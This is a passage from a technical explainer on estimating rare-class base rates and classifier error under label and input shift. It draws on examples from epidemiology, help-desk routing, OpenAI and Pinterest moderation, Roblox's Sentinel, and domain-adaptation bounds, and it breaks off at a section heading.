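In the example, the classifier flags 10,356 messages in a million, or 1.0356%. The estimate is (1.0356 − 1) / (90 − 1), which gives the correct 0.04%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the raw share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails if recall equals the false positive rate, because a positive result then carries no information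 about the disease.

When a class is rare, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can make the corrected estimate very inaccurate. Suppose the live false positive rate is 1.05% and the company still assumes 1%. The classifier flags 1.0856% of messages, and the estimate becomes 0.096%, more than twice the true rate. If the live false positive rate is 0.95%, the estimate is negative. The same error hardly matters for a common class. With a base rate of 20% and a live false positive rate of 1.05%, the company would estimate 20.04%.

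Testing on more data reduces the error only slowly. With 39,600 harmless test messages, the measured false positive rate has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, the same size as the error above. To estimate a base rate of 0.04% with a standard error of 0.004 points, the company would need about 7.8 million harmless test messages, even if live traffic had the same false positive rate as the test.

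This problem affected an early survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, whose revised estimate, before weighting for demographics, was that 1.2% of residents had antibodies. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives the test's false positive rate as 0.5%, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 1.2%. The uncertainty about false positives was therefore nearly as large as the estimate, and one reanalysis put the share of residents with antibodies between 0% and 2.1%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the standard correction for test errors because it treats the error rates as exactly known, and note that it often gives negative estimates.

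### The confusion-matrix method

With several classes, an operator needs to know how often the classifier confuses each class with every other. A confusion matrix records this, using labelled held-out data. Suppose the help-desk company's classifier sorts messages into three queues, and sign-in problems surge after a server failure:

| True class | Sent to sign-in | Sent to billing | Sent to other |
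|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Billing | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Other | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The company observes that the classifier now sends 48.5% of live messages to sign-in, 20% to billing and 31.5% to other. Each observed share gives one equation. For sign-in it is:

48.5% = 0.90 × sign-in share + 0.10 × billing share + 0.05 × other share

Solving the three equations together gives true shares of 50%, 20% and 30%.

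Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, analyse this method and prove that its estimates approach the true shares as the samples grow, under three assumptions:

- Inputs within each class look the same in training and in live traffic, which is the label-shift assumption.
- Every class that occurs in live traffic also occurs in the training data.
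- The confusion matrix is invertible, meaning that the equations have exactly one solution.

The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its errors differ enough between classes. If it cannot distinguish two classes at all, the equations cannot separate their shares, but the operator can merge them and still estimate the rest.

Lipton and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated ratios between live and training shares. For a perfect classifier, the bound on the squared error grows with the inverse square of the rarest class's training share. They therefore advise developers who can choose their training examples to include equal numbers from each class and correct for the live shares afterwards. When a class is rare in live traffic, random error can push its estimated share below zero, so the researchers replace negative ratios with zero before using them to retrain a model.

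Under the same assumptions, the class shares have changed if and only if the mix of the classifier's predictions has changed. An operator can therefore test for label shift by comparing predictions, which is easier than comparing whole inputs. When Lipton and colleagues removed half the images of one digit from a dataset of handwritten digits, their test on predictions detected the change more often than a kernel test on the images.

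### The expectation-maximisation method

Many classifiers give a probability for each class, and the confusion-matrix method loses some of this information when it counts only the final decisions. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the probabilities directly. Their method applies expectation-maximisation, a general technique for estimating quantities when some of the data is missing. Here the missing data is the live labels:

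1. Assume that live traffic has the same class shares as the training data.
2. For each live input, multiply the probability of each class by its estimated live share divided by its training share. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Average the new probabilities over all live inputs to get new estimates of the class shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

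Suppose a company trained a classifier on equal numbers of urgent and ordinary messages. Among 1,000 live messages, it gives 260 a 90% probability of being urgent and 740 a 10% probability. The method's estimate of the urgent share starts at 50%, falls to 30.8%, 24.3%, 21.9% and 20.8%, and settles at 20%. The method also corrects each message's probability. A message that began at 90% ends at about 69%, because urgent messages are less common in live traffic than in the training data.

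Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data, using a neural network trained on 500 examples from each of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, expectation-maximisation estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. Correcting the probabilities with expectation-maximisation raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% obtained with the true shares. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, expectation-maximisation gave the closer estimate for diabetes and breast cancer, and the confusion-matrix method did for liver disorders. The lowest share in these tests was 10%, which is 250 times the self-harm rate in the example above, so the results are weak evidence of how well either method works for very rare classes.

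The method needs calibrated probabilities. Of the messages that the classifier gives an 80% probability of being urgent, about 80% should be urgent. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) used held-out data to adjust the probabilities, including a separate correction for each class. After this adjustment, expectation-maximisation outperformed two versions of the confusion-matrix approach on image datasets, including one for detecting diabetic eye disease. A common adjustment without the class corrections worked less well because it left the average probabilities for some classes too high.

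They also proved that the method cannot settle on an answer that is only locally best, a possibility that Saerens and colleagues had left open. They showed that if the training shares in step 2 come from counting labels, and the classifier's average probabilities differ from those counts, the method estimates a shift even when nothing has changed. Using the average probabilities on held-out data instead removes this error.

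*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes these two families of methods as the state of the art for correcting an existing classifier. It notes that later work rarely mentions the original paper's requirement that the classifier be reasonably accurate.

### When the label-shift assumption fails

The label-shift assumption is most plausible when the class causes the input. Lipton and colleagues use the example of pneumonia, where an outbreak makes the disease more common but doesn't change how it looks on an X-ray. Suppose a hospital's classifier used to flag 0.1% of patients and now flags 5%. If an outbreak caused the rise, the correction can estimate its size. If the cause is instead a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images, the same calculation will wrongly indicate an outbreak.

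A small change within the harmless class can mislead an operator. In the self-harm example, suppose that pasted logs become 10% of harmless messages, and the classifier flags 1.5% of them, against 1% of other harmless messages. The overall false positive rate rises to 1.05%, and the estimated self-harm rate rises from 0.04% to 0.096%, even though no one has sent more messages about self-harm. The company could avoid the error only by labelling some pasted logs, which are missing from its training data.

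Lipton and colleagues point out that hidden causes can also break the assumption. If a clinic starts to treat older patients, their age may affect both how many have pneumonia and how healthy lungs look on an X-ray. Neither label shift nor input shift then describes the change correctly.

The researchers propose a check that needs no live labels. An analyst weights the training examples by the estimated change in each class's share, then compares them with live inputs using a kernel measure such as maximum mean discrepancy. If label shift explains the whole change, the weighted training inputs should match live traffic apart from sampling error. The check is unlikely to detect a change within a very rare class. If people began to describe self-harm in new words, only 0.04% of inputs would look different. Pullu and colleagues' test on retail data was unreliable when fewer than 0.6% of rows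 had changed.

### Sampling and labelling rare classes

Labelling a random sample avoids the label-shift assumption, but rare classes require many labels. If an operator labels n random inputs and finds no example of a class, the class's base rate π is probably below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The chance of finding none is (1 − π)ⁿ, which is 5% when π ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

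If the company labels 1,000 messages and finds none about self-harm, it can conclude only that the base rate is probably below 0.3%. At a true rate of 0.04%, it has a 67% chance of finding none in a sample that size, and it would need 7,500 labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one. To estimate the rate with a standard error of about a tenth of its value, it would need roughly 100 self-harm messages, which would take about 250,000 labels.

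Recall is even harder to measure. In the example with a million messages, the 40 self-harm messages the classifier misses are among 989,644 unflagged ones. The company would have to label about 74,000 random unflagged messages for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

The rule also applies to false positives. A classifier that raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless test messages could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.3%. At 90% recall and the same base rate, its live precision would then be only 11%.

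Operators can find rare examples faster by choosing inputs that an existing classifier scores highly. About 35 in every 1,000 flagged messages would concern self-harm, compared with 0.4 in every 1,000 random ones. Operators can also choose the inputs with the most uncertain classifications, since labels for these may improve the classifier more. Both methods distort the class shares in the sample, so operators have to weight each label by one divided by the input's chance of selection.

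Suppose the company labels 1,000 of the 10,356 flagged messages and 1,000 of the 989,644 unflagged ones. It finds 35 self-harm messages in the flagged sample and none in the unflagged sample. The unweighted share is 35/2,000, or 1.75%, which is 44 times the true rate. Each message in the flagged sample represents about 10.4 flagged messages, so the weighted count is 362 and the estimated rate is 0.036%.

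The weights correct the bias, but they can make the estimate unstable. Each labelled message in the unflagged sample stands for about 990 messages. If the company had found one self-harm message in that sample, the estimate would have jumped to 0.135%. If it labelled only flagged or uncertain messages, the rest would have no chance of selection, and no weighting could account for the self-harm messages the classifier had missed among them.

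*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks each policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant, which gives even low-scoring items a chance of being selected. Because the estimate corrects for these chances, a change in the risk model usually makes the result less precise without biasing it.

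A language model labels the sampled items at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, but its mistakes bring back the false-positive problem. If 0.1% of views go to content that breaks a policy, a labeller with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would overestimate that share by 90%. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate of violating views, or when comparison with human labels shows a large enough bias. It measures the labeller's error rates on a subset of the same weighted samples, so that they reflect the content people see. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how the company also checks its labellers against a set of examples labelled by policy experts.

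### OpenAI's moderation classifier

OpenAI had to find rare classes in live traffic when it built a classifier for undesired text in 2022. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that self-harm appeared in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. At those rates, 10,000 random prompts would contain about four examples of self-harm and two of hateful threats.

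Public datasets offered more examples, but models trained on them did badly on OpenAI's traffic. Live prompts were usually much longer, and many contained examples that users had written to show a language model what to do. The public texts were mostly short and often came from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter. The datasets also defined the categories differently. One model learned to treat the "#" character as a sign of hate, probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets.

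For some categories, the researchers began with texts generated by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. They then collected live prompts in repeated rounds. In each round, they masked personal information in a large random sample, scored the prompts with the latest classifier, and selected some for labelling in three ways:

- A random stream kept part of the data close to the live mix.
- A high-score stream chose prompts that the classifier considered likely to be undesired.
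- An uncertainty stream chose prompts with scores closest to 0.5.

They combined the streams and weighted the prompts by their metadata to make the selection more varied. This weighting did not undo the bias from choosing by score, so the combined data could not be used to estimate base rates.

To test the method, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 live prompts, labelled about 2,000 of them and retrained the classifier. They ran the procedure once with the three streams and once with random sampling alone. About 40% of the prompts from the three streams had at least one undesired label, against 3.4% of the random ones, and the classifier improved more in every category than it did with random sampling alone.

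A separate experiment compared classifiers trained on different data. The table gives the class shares from the sampling experiment, followed by these classifiers' scores on live prompts. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the base rate.

| Category | Random sample | Three streams | Ratio | Score, public data | Score, live data added |
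|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 | 0.698 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 | 0.417 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 | 0.490 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 | 0.258 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 | 0.063 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 | 0.592 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 | 0.393 | 0.851 |
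| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 | 0.165 | 0.443 |

The largest ratios are imprecise. Three rounds of about 2,000 labels make about 6,000, so the random sample contained only about two hateful threats, compared with 40 from the three streams. One more threat in the random sample would have lowered the ratio from 22 to about 15. Such small counts may also explain why the self-harm rate in this sample is 0.09%, more than twice the 0.04% the researchers report elsewhere.

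The scores rose in every category when the researchers added live data, most for self-harm. The final dataset combined about 90,000 public examples, 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled live prompts. With only the synthetic examples added to the public data, the self-harm score rose to just 0.086, and the graphic violence score fell from 0.165 to 0.093. More data was therefore not enough to produce the gains, although the researchers designed the synthetic examples mainly to reduce bias against demographic groups.

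These results support the view that better coverage of live traffic reduces errors, but they do not isolate the effect of coverage, because the live prompts also came with labels that followed OpenAI's own definitions. The self-harm scores may also be imprecise. The researchers describe the validation set as about 5,500 samples from live traffic, and a random sample of that size would contain only two to five self-harm prompts.

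Unlabelled live prompts also helped. The researchers used 100,000 of them to train a model to represent public and live text in ways that were hard to tell apart, and the self-harm score rose from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the training data included labelled live prompts, the same technique raised the score only from 0.621 to 0.632.

Class imbalance also affected the checks on human labellers, because two people who label nearly everything as harmless will agree almost all the time, even if they disagree about every rare case. For each category, the auditors therefore reviewed ten prompts that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had given a probability above 50%.

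### Base rates that operators have reported since 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often conversations with its chatbot ChatGPT show signs of mental distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives separate rates for users and messages:

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
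| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rates are higher for users than for messages, partly because a user may send hundreds of messages in a week and is counted if even one is relevant. For suicide, the definitions also differ. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. A base rate is therefore unclear without its unit and definition.

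Even the low percentages represent many people. Çelebi (2025) points out in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* that 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly users is over a million.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially, since small differences in measurement have a large effect on such low rates. It also says it must accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the relevant conversations, and compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Messages with signs of psychosis or mania are equally rare. At that rate, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 0.9%. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders cannot correct the estimates or judge how uncertain they are.

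The online game platform Roblox looks for an even rarer class, conversations in which an adult may be grooming a child. Its Sentinel system scans more than six billion chat messages a day, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources Sentinel AI to detect harmful chat messages*. A false positive rate of 1% per message would produce 60 million false alarms daily. Sentinel handles the imbalance with contrastive learning, which trains a model to place similar examples close together and different ones far apart, according to InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* (2025). The system looks for patterns across conversations because messages that seem friendly individually may look different within a longer history.

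PocketGamer.biz reports that Roblox trained Sentinel on past violations of its child-safety policy, so its training data may cover new forms of grooming poorly. Roblox (2025) credits Sentinel with helping staff submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to a US clearing house in the first half of 2025. That is roughly one report for every 900 million messages, but it is not a base rate, because one report may concern many messages and the system may miss other cases. The count also leaves out the number of alerts that staff investigated and dismissed, which is needed to calculate precision.

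## What theory says coverage can and cannot guarantee

Coverage depends only on the inputs, but accuracy also depends on the correct answers. A guarantee that links coverage to accuracy therefore needs an assumption about how the correct answers in live traffic relate to those in the training data. The most favourable assumption is input shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input stays the same.

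### Reweighting under input shift

Under input shift, an operator can calculate live error from labelled held-out data alone. Each mistake counts in proportion to the density ratio (live share divided by training share) for that kind of input:

Live error = average over the training mix of (density ratio × error)

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, used such weights when fitting a model, so that examples typical of live traffic count for more. For the help-desk classifier without the pasted logs, the calculation is:

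| Kind of message | Training share | Live share | Density ratio | Error rate | Errors per 100, training mix | Errors per 100, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short English | 80% | 55.6% | 0.69 | 4% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Long English | 15% | 22.2% | 1.48 | 8% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Spanish | 5% | 22.2% | 4.44 | 20% | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 5.4 | 8.4 |

The weighted estimate is less precise than the ordinary held-out score. A held-out set of 1,000 messages contains only about 50 in Spanish, but they account for more than half of the estimated live error. Weighting roughly doubles the standard error, from 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

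An operator who knows only the overall held-out error can still set an upper limit, because no mistake can count for more than the largest density ratio:

Live error ≤ largest density ratio × error on the training mix

Here the limit on live error is 4.44 × 5.4%, or 24%, nearly three times the true figure of 8.4%. The limit is loose because it must hold even if nearly all the mistakes are in Spanish. If the classifier got every Spanish message wrong and made its few remaining mistakes on long English messages, held-out error would still be 5.4%, but live error would be 22.8%.

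Pasted logs make the limit infinite because they are 10% of live traffic and 0% of the training data. Reweighting fails too, because the held-out set contains no logs to weight. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses these weights only when every kind of live input also occurs in the training distribution.

The company can get a finite bound on live error by treating the logs separately. The other 90% of traffic produces 7.6 errors per hundred live messages, and the logs, which make up the remaining 10%, can add anywhere from 0 to 10 more. Live error is between 7.6% and 17.6%, and the true figure is 10.6%. Coverage guarantees this range because the uncovered share limits how many errors the held-out data could have missed. But the guarantee also requires messages within each group to look the same in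 training and in live traffic. If live Spanish messages are longer than those in training, the 20% error rate may no longer apply to them.

### A guarantee for nearest-neighbour classifiers

Most datasets do not divide into four neat groups, so theorists also define coverage by distance. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, prove a simple bound for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. One training example within a chosen radius is enough to cover an input, and the input's surroundings are pure if every possible input within that radius has the same correct label. Then:

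Error ≤ uncovered share + share of inputs with impure surroundings

The proof has two cases. If the classifier gets a covered input wrong, the training example it copied lies within the radius and has a different label from the input, so the input's surroundings are impure. All other mistakes are on uncovered inputs, so their rate is at most the uncovered share.

A larger radius covers more traffic but can also leave more inputs with impure surroundings. Suppose a small radius covers 70% of live traffic and leaves 5% of inputs with impure surroundings, which limits the error to 35%. A larger radius might cover 95% but leave 40% impure, which raises the limit to 45%. An operator can calculate the uncovered share without live labels, but not the impure share. Yehuda and colleagues estimate purity by grouping unlabelled inputs into as many clusters as there are classes and treating each cluster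 as a class. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that the clusters match the real classes.

For other classifiers, a bound by Sener and Savarese uses the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any input in a pool to its nearest labelled example. A model's average loss on the whole pool differs from its average loss on the labelled part by at most a constant times this radius, plus a small allowance for chance. The constant is larger when the correct label can change more abruptly between nearby inputs.

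*Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) calculated what the bound requires on real images. With the original constant, the covering radius had to be so small that the labelled sample would include the whole pool. A tighter constant still required a radius smaller than the shortest distance between two images of different classes. A selection method designed to shrink the radius reached that point only after labelling 54% of a pool of 1,297 handwritten digits, and 90% of a second pool of 2,000. By the time the bound could give useful information, copying the nearest label was already correct for every image in the pool.

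### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

A more general result does not require the correct answers to stay the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider all the models that a training method could produce, such as every possible straight-line boundary between two classes. For any of these models, with high probability:

Live error ≤ error on the training mix + ½ × divergence + sampling allowance + λ

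- **Error on the training mix** is what a held-out score estimates.
- **Divergence** measures how differently the two sets of inputs look to this family of models. Half of it is the largest difference between training and live traffic in how often any two of the models disagree.
- **The sampling allowance** covers the error from estimating divergence with a finite number of unlabelled inputs.
- **λ** is the lowest total that any single model in the family can achieve when its error on the training mix is added to its error on live traffic.

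The proof compares the company's model with the model that achieves λ:

1. The company's live error is at most the other model's live error plus the rate at which the two models disagree on live traffic.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the training mix plus half the divergence.
3. On the training mix, two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors.

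Adding these up gives the bound, apart from the sampling allowance. Ben-David and colleagues state it for two classes, but these steps work for any number of queues.

In the help-desk example with pasted logs included, half the divergence can be as large as 30 points. It reaches that value if two models agree on short English messages and disagree on all others, which rise from 20% of the training data to 50% of live traffic. The limit on live error is then 5.4% + 30% + λ, or at least 35.4%. The true live error is 10.6%, so the limit is loose, but it stays finite even with the logs included.

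The sampling allowance can be large enough to make the bound useless. It grows with the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 100 and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the allowance is 1.78 with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each side, which exceeds the maximum possible error rate of 1. With a million inputs from each side, it is still 0.22.

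More unlabelled inputs shrink the sampling allowance, but they do not show how large λ is. In the earlier example where refunds move from billing to returns, suppose refunds make up 10% of messages in both training and live traffic and the overall mix is unchanged. Divergence is then zero, but any single model that sends all refunds to one team gets them wrong in either the training data or live traffic, so λ is at least 10%. If the classifier routed every refund correctly before the change, its error rises from 5.4% to 15.4%, yet an operator who assumed λ was zero would see no reason for concern.

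Ben-David and colleagues consider a small λ the most relevant case, in which the training error and the divergence mostly determine the bound. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) argues that λ is usually intractable to compute and often makes the bound very loose. It replaces λ with the distance between the correct answers in the two settings, which is easier to interpret but still requires labels from live traffic to measure.

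### Two worlds with identical inputs

The problem with λ is an example of a more general limit. Suppose the help-desk company changes its routing rules. Billing takes over many topics that the classifier had been wrongly sending there when customers wrote in Spanish, so those answers become correct. Many topics from long English messages move to a new contracts team, which the classifier has no queue for, so it can't route them correctly.

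| Kind of message | Training examples | Live share | Accuracy, old rules | Accuracy, new rules | Errors per 100 live messages, old rules | Errors per 100 live messages, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short English | 8,000 | 50% | 96% | 96% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Long English | 1,500 | 20% | 92% | 70% | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Spanish | 500 | 20% | 80% | 96% | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Pasted logs | 0 | 10% | 70% | 70% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
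| Total | 10,000 | 100% | 89.4% | 88.2% | 10.6 | 11.8 |

With a minimum of 1,000 examples, coverage is 70% under both sets of rules. Errors rise only slightly, from 10.6 to 11.8 per hundred messages, but half of them now come from long English messages, a well-covered group. A coverage warning now flags 3.8 errors per hundred messages, down from 7.0.

No analysis of the unlabelled messages could reveal the change. The messages are the same under both sets of rules, and so are their embeddings, their distances from the training data and the classifier's outputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the general point that the distribution of a monitoring statistic calculated from the inputs can change only if the distribution of the inputs changes. A larger sample does not help. It gives a more precise estimate of the input distribution,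 but the same inputs remain compatible with different labels, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains.

Garg and colleagues prove that an operator who knows the entire training distribution and the exact mix of live inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's live accuracy only by making further assumptions. Those assumptions must leave a single possibility for how likely each label is, given the input.

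They also show that two standard assumptions can give different answers from the same data. Take a made-up example in which half of the training messages are urgent. The word "now" appears in 90% of urgent messages and 30% of ordinary ones, and a classifier flags every message that contains it. Its error on the training mix is 20%. In live traffic, the share of messages with the word falls from 60% to 36%:

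- Under input shift, 75% of messages with the word are still urgent, as are 12.5% of those without it. Live error is 17%.
- Under label shift, the word is as common within each class as before, so the urgent share must have fallen to 10%. Live error is 28%.

Messages with and without the word are both common in the training data, so coverage is complete in both cases. The operator still cannot tell whether the classifier has become better or worse.

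Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, use an extreme version of the argument. They compare two cases in which live traffic has the same inputs as the training data. The labels are also the same in the first case, but every label is reversed in the second. A procedure that sees no live labels can't distinguish the two cases, so if it approves an accurate classifier in the first, it must also approve it in the second, where the classifier is nearly always wrong. Therefore no such procedure can guarantee an error much below λ.

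Klivans and colleagues call this construction contrived, and real labels are rarely so adversarial. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) notes that nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular classifier fail. Guarantees are also possible under narrower assumptions. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), for example, identifies live error without live labels by assuming input shift and some further conditions. But such assumptions have to come from outside the unlabelled data. The help-desk company can find out whether its routing rules have changed by asking the people who set them, but not by measuring coverage.

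### Why well-covered inputs can still produce errors

Better coverage of the inputs does not help when the correct answers change. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are likely to be right, and notes that density ratios cannot correct for such a change if the inputs stay the same. In its experiments, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 after a change of 5% severity, but only by roughly halving the share of inputs that the system answered. At 10% severity, the recalibrated system answered none of the inputs.

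Even if the rules stay fixed, some inputs have no single predictable answer. Equilbey gives an extreme case in which every label is a coin toss. A model that sees one labelled example and predicts the same label everywhere makes no training errors, but it is wrong about half the time on new inputs. An input's distance from the example makes no difference, because the loss and the label probabilities are the same for every input. In a help desk, the equivalent would be a type of message that experienced staff route differently from one another. Shahbazi and Asudeh criticise earlier coverage methods for ignoring such conflicts between labels.

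Other inputs are hard because they lie close to the boundary between two classes. Suppose a payment needs review if its risk score exceeds some unknown threshold. The training data contains thousands of payments with scores between 0 and 10, where those up to 4.9 are labelled safe and those from 5.1 upwards are labelled as needing review. A live payment with a score of 5.0 is close to many of these examples, but they don't determine its correct label.

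Coverage can also be misleading when a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that happens to go with the right answer in the training data. Suppose the training data includes 1,900 messages about signing in and 100 about billing from a company's mobile app. A classifier that sends every app message to sign-in gets 95% of them right. The company then adds a payment page to the app, and half of the live app messages are about billing. App messages are still well covered by count, but accuracy on them falls to 50%. To find the gap, an operator would have to count app messages by topic, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict.

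### Why uncovered inputs can still be correct

The payment example also shows why low coverage doesn't always cause errors. A payment with a score of 100 is far outside the training range, yet every threshold that fits the training data marks it for review. If the correct rule is a threshold, the classifier will get this payment right, though it may still get the nearby payment at 5.0 wrong.

Klivans and colleagues turn this idea into a test. For straight-line boundaries that pass through the origin, they use training data to narrow down the possible boundaries, then count how many unlabelled live inputs fall where those boundaries give different labels. If few do, the procedure certifies the classifier, however far the other inputs are from the training data. The certificate assumes that one boundary is correct for both training and live traffic.

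Such tests can be impractical for more flexible rules, such as monotone rules on yes/no features, where changing a "no" to a "yes" can never move the answer from positive to negative. Klivans and colleagues prove that, when the number of features d is large enough, any such test needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or live inputs. With 1,000 features, that would be about a trillion.

The same principle applies to numerical predictions. Suppose a courier charges £5 plus £2 per kilogram, and the training data contains parcels of up to 10 kg. A model that learns this formula will correctly price a 50 kg parcel at £105, while a nearest-neighbour model would charge £25, the price of the heaviest parcel in its data. Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3* that when a linear model has the correct form, its average squared error on shifted inputs is the unavoidable noise plus a term inversely proportional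 to the number of training examples. Tian credits Shimodaira with the first analysis of this effect.

But a good fit on the training data does not prove that the formula continues beyond it. If the courier adds a surcharge above 30 kg, the same model fits the training data just as well and gives the wrong price for the 50 kg parcel. Even knowing that the formula is linear may not be enough. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) constructs a case in which every training input and output is zero. Every straight line through the origin fits this data perfectly, so a rare but very large live input can produce a very large error. Without some limit on the live outputs, no amount of this training data gives a useful guarantee.

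### Coverage in high dimensions

Inputs such as images and text have many features, which makes complete coverage almost impossible. Suppose each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and an example covers every input within 0.1 of it on all features. Covering every possible input then takes at least 5 examples for one feature, 25 for two, about 390,000 for eight, and about 95 trillion for twenty.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, make a related argument using the convex hull of the training data. For points on a page, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when a new input lies inside the hull and extrapolates otherwise. If points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points,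 which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in embeddings of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, computed by a network already trained on it. With 10 of the embedding's 512 numbers, 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but the share was 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They conclude that current models almost always extrapolate. Since these models often perform very well, being outside the hull is not a sign of poor accuracy. It is not a sign of a shift either, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) likewise notes that data with many underlying dimensions requires extrapolation even when the distribution has not changed.

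This is a strong objection to defining coverage by the convex hull of the training data, because nearly every input would count as uncovered, whether or not the model handled it well. It is a weaker objection to definitions based on distance. If the training points form a ring, for example, the centre is inside the hull but far from all of them, while a point just outside the ring is outside the hull but close to several.

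Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that trained networks represent their inputs with far fewer effective dimensions. For small networks that classify digits and everyday images, Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128 values in each classifier's last hidden layer into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. With eight numbers, and sometimes only four, the classifiers worked about as well on the reconstructed values as on the originals. In this compressed space, almost all test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

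Balestriero and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They showed that even a one-dimensional curve can need exponentially many examples if it winds through many dimensions. They also warned that common data compression methods can make outlying points appear to lie inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression hardly changes accuracy, so it at least preserves the information the classifier needs.

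Bonnasse-Gahot also compared hull membership with distance to the nearest training image as predictors of whether the classifier was right. The comparison was possible with each image represented by 16 numbers, because about half of the test images were then inside the hull. Distance was the better predictor, although this did not hold under some distance measures for the simpler networks on everyday images.

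That supports measuring coverage by distance in a learned representation, but these test images came from the same distribution as the training images. A compressed representation may leave out the feature that makes a live input new. If the help-desk classifier never had to distinguish logs from ordinary prose, its representation could place a pasted log next to a familiar English message, and the log would count as covered.

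## Controlled experiments on whether low coverage predicts errors

In theory, a model can perform well on inputs that its training data barely covers and still make errors on inputs that are well covered. To find out how often either happens, researchers need experiments in which they know how the inputs changed and what the correct answers are. They usually train a model on one set of inputs, test it on another that differs in a known way, and compare the errors with some measure of the difference. The results depend partly on which measure they choose.

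### Harmful and harmless shifts

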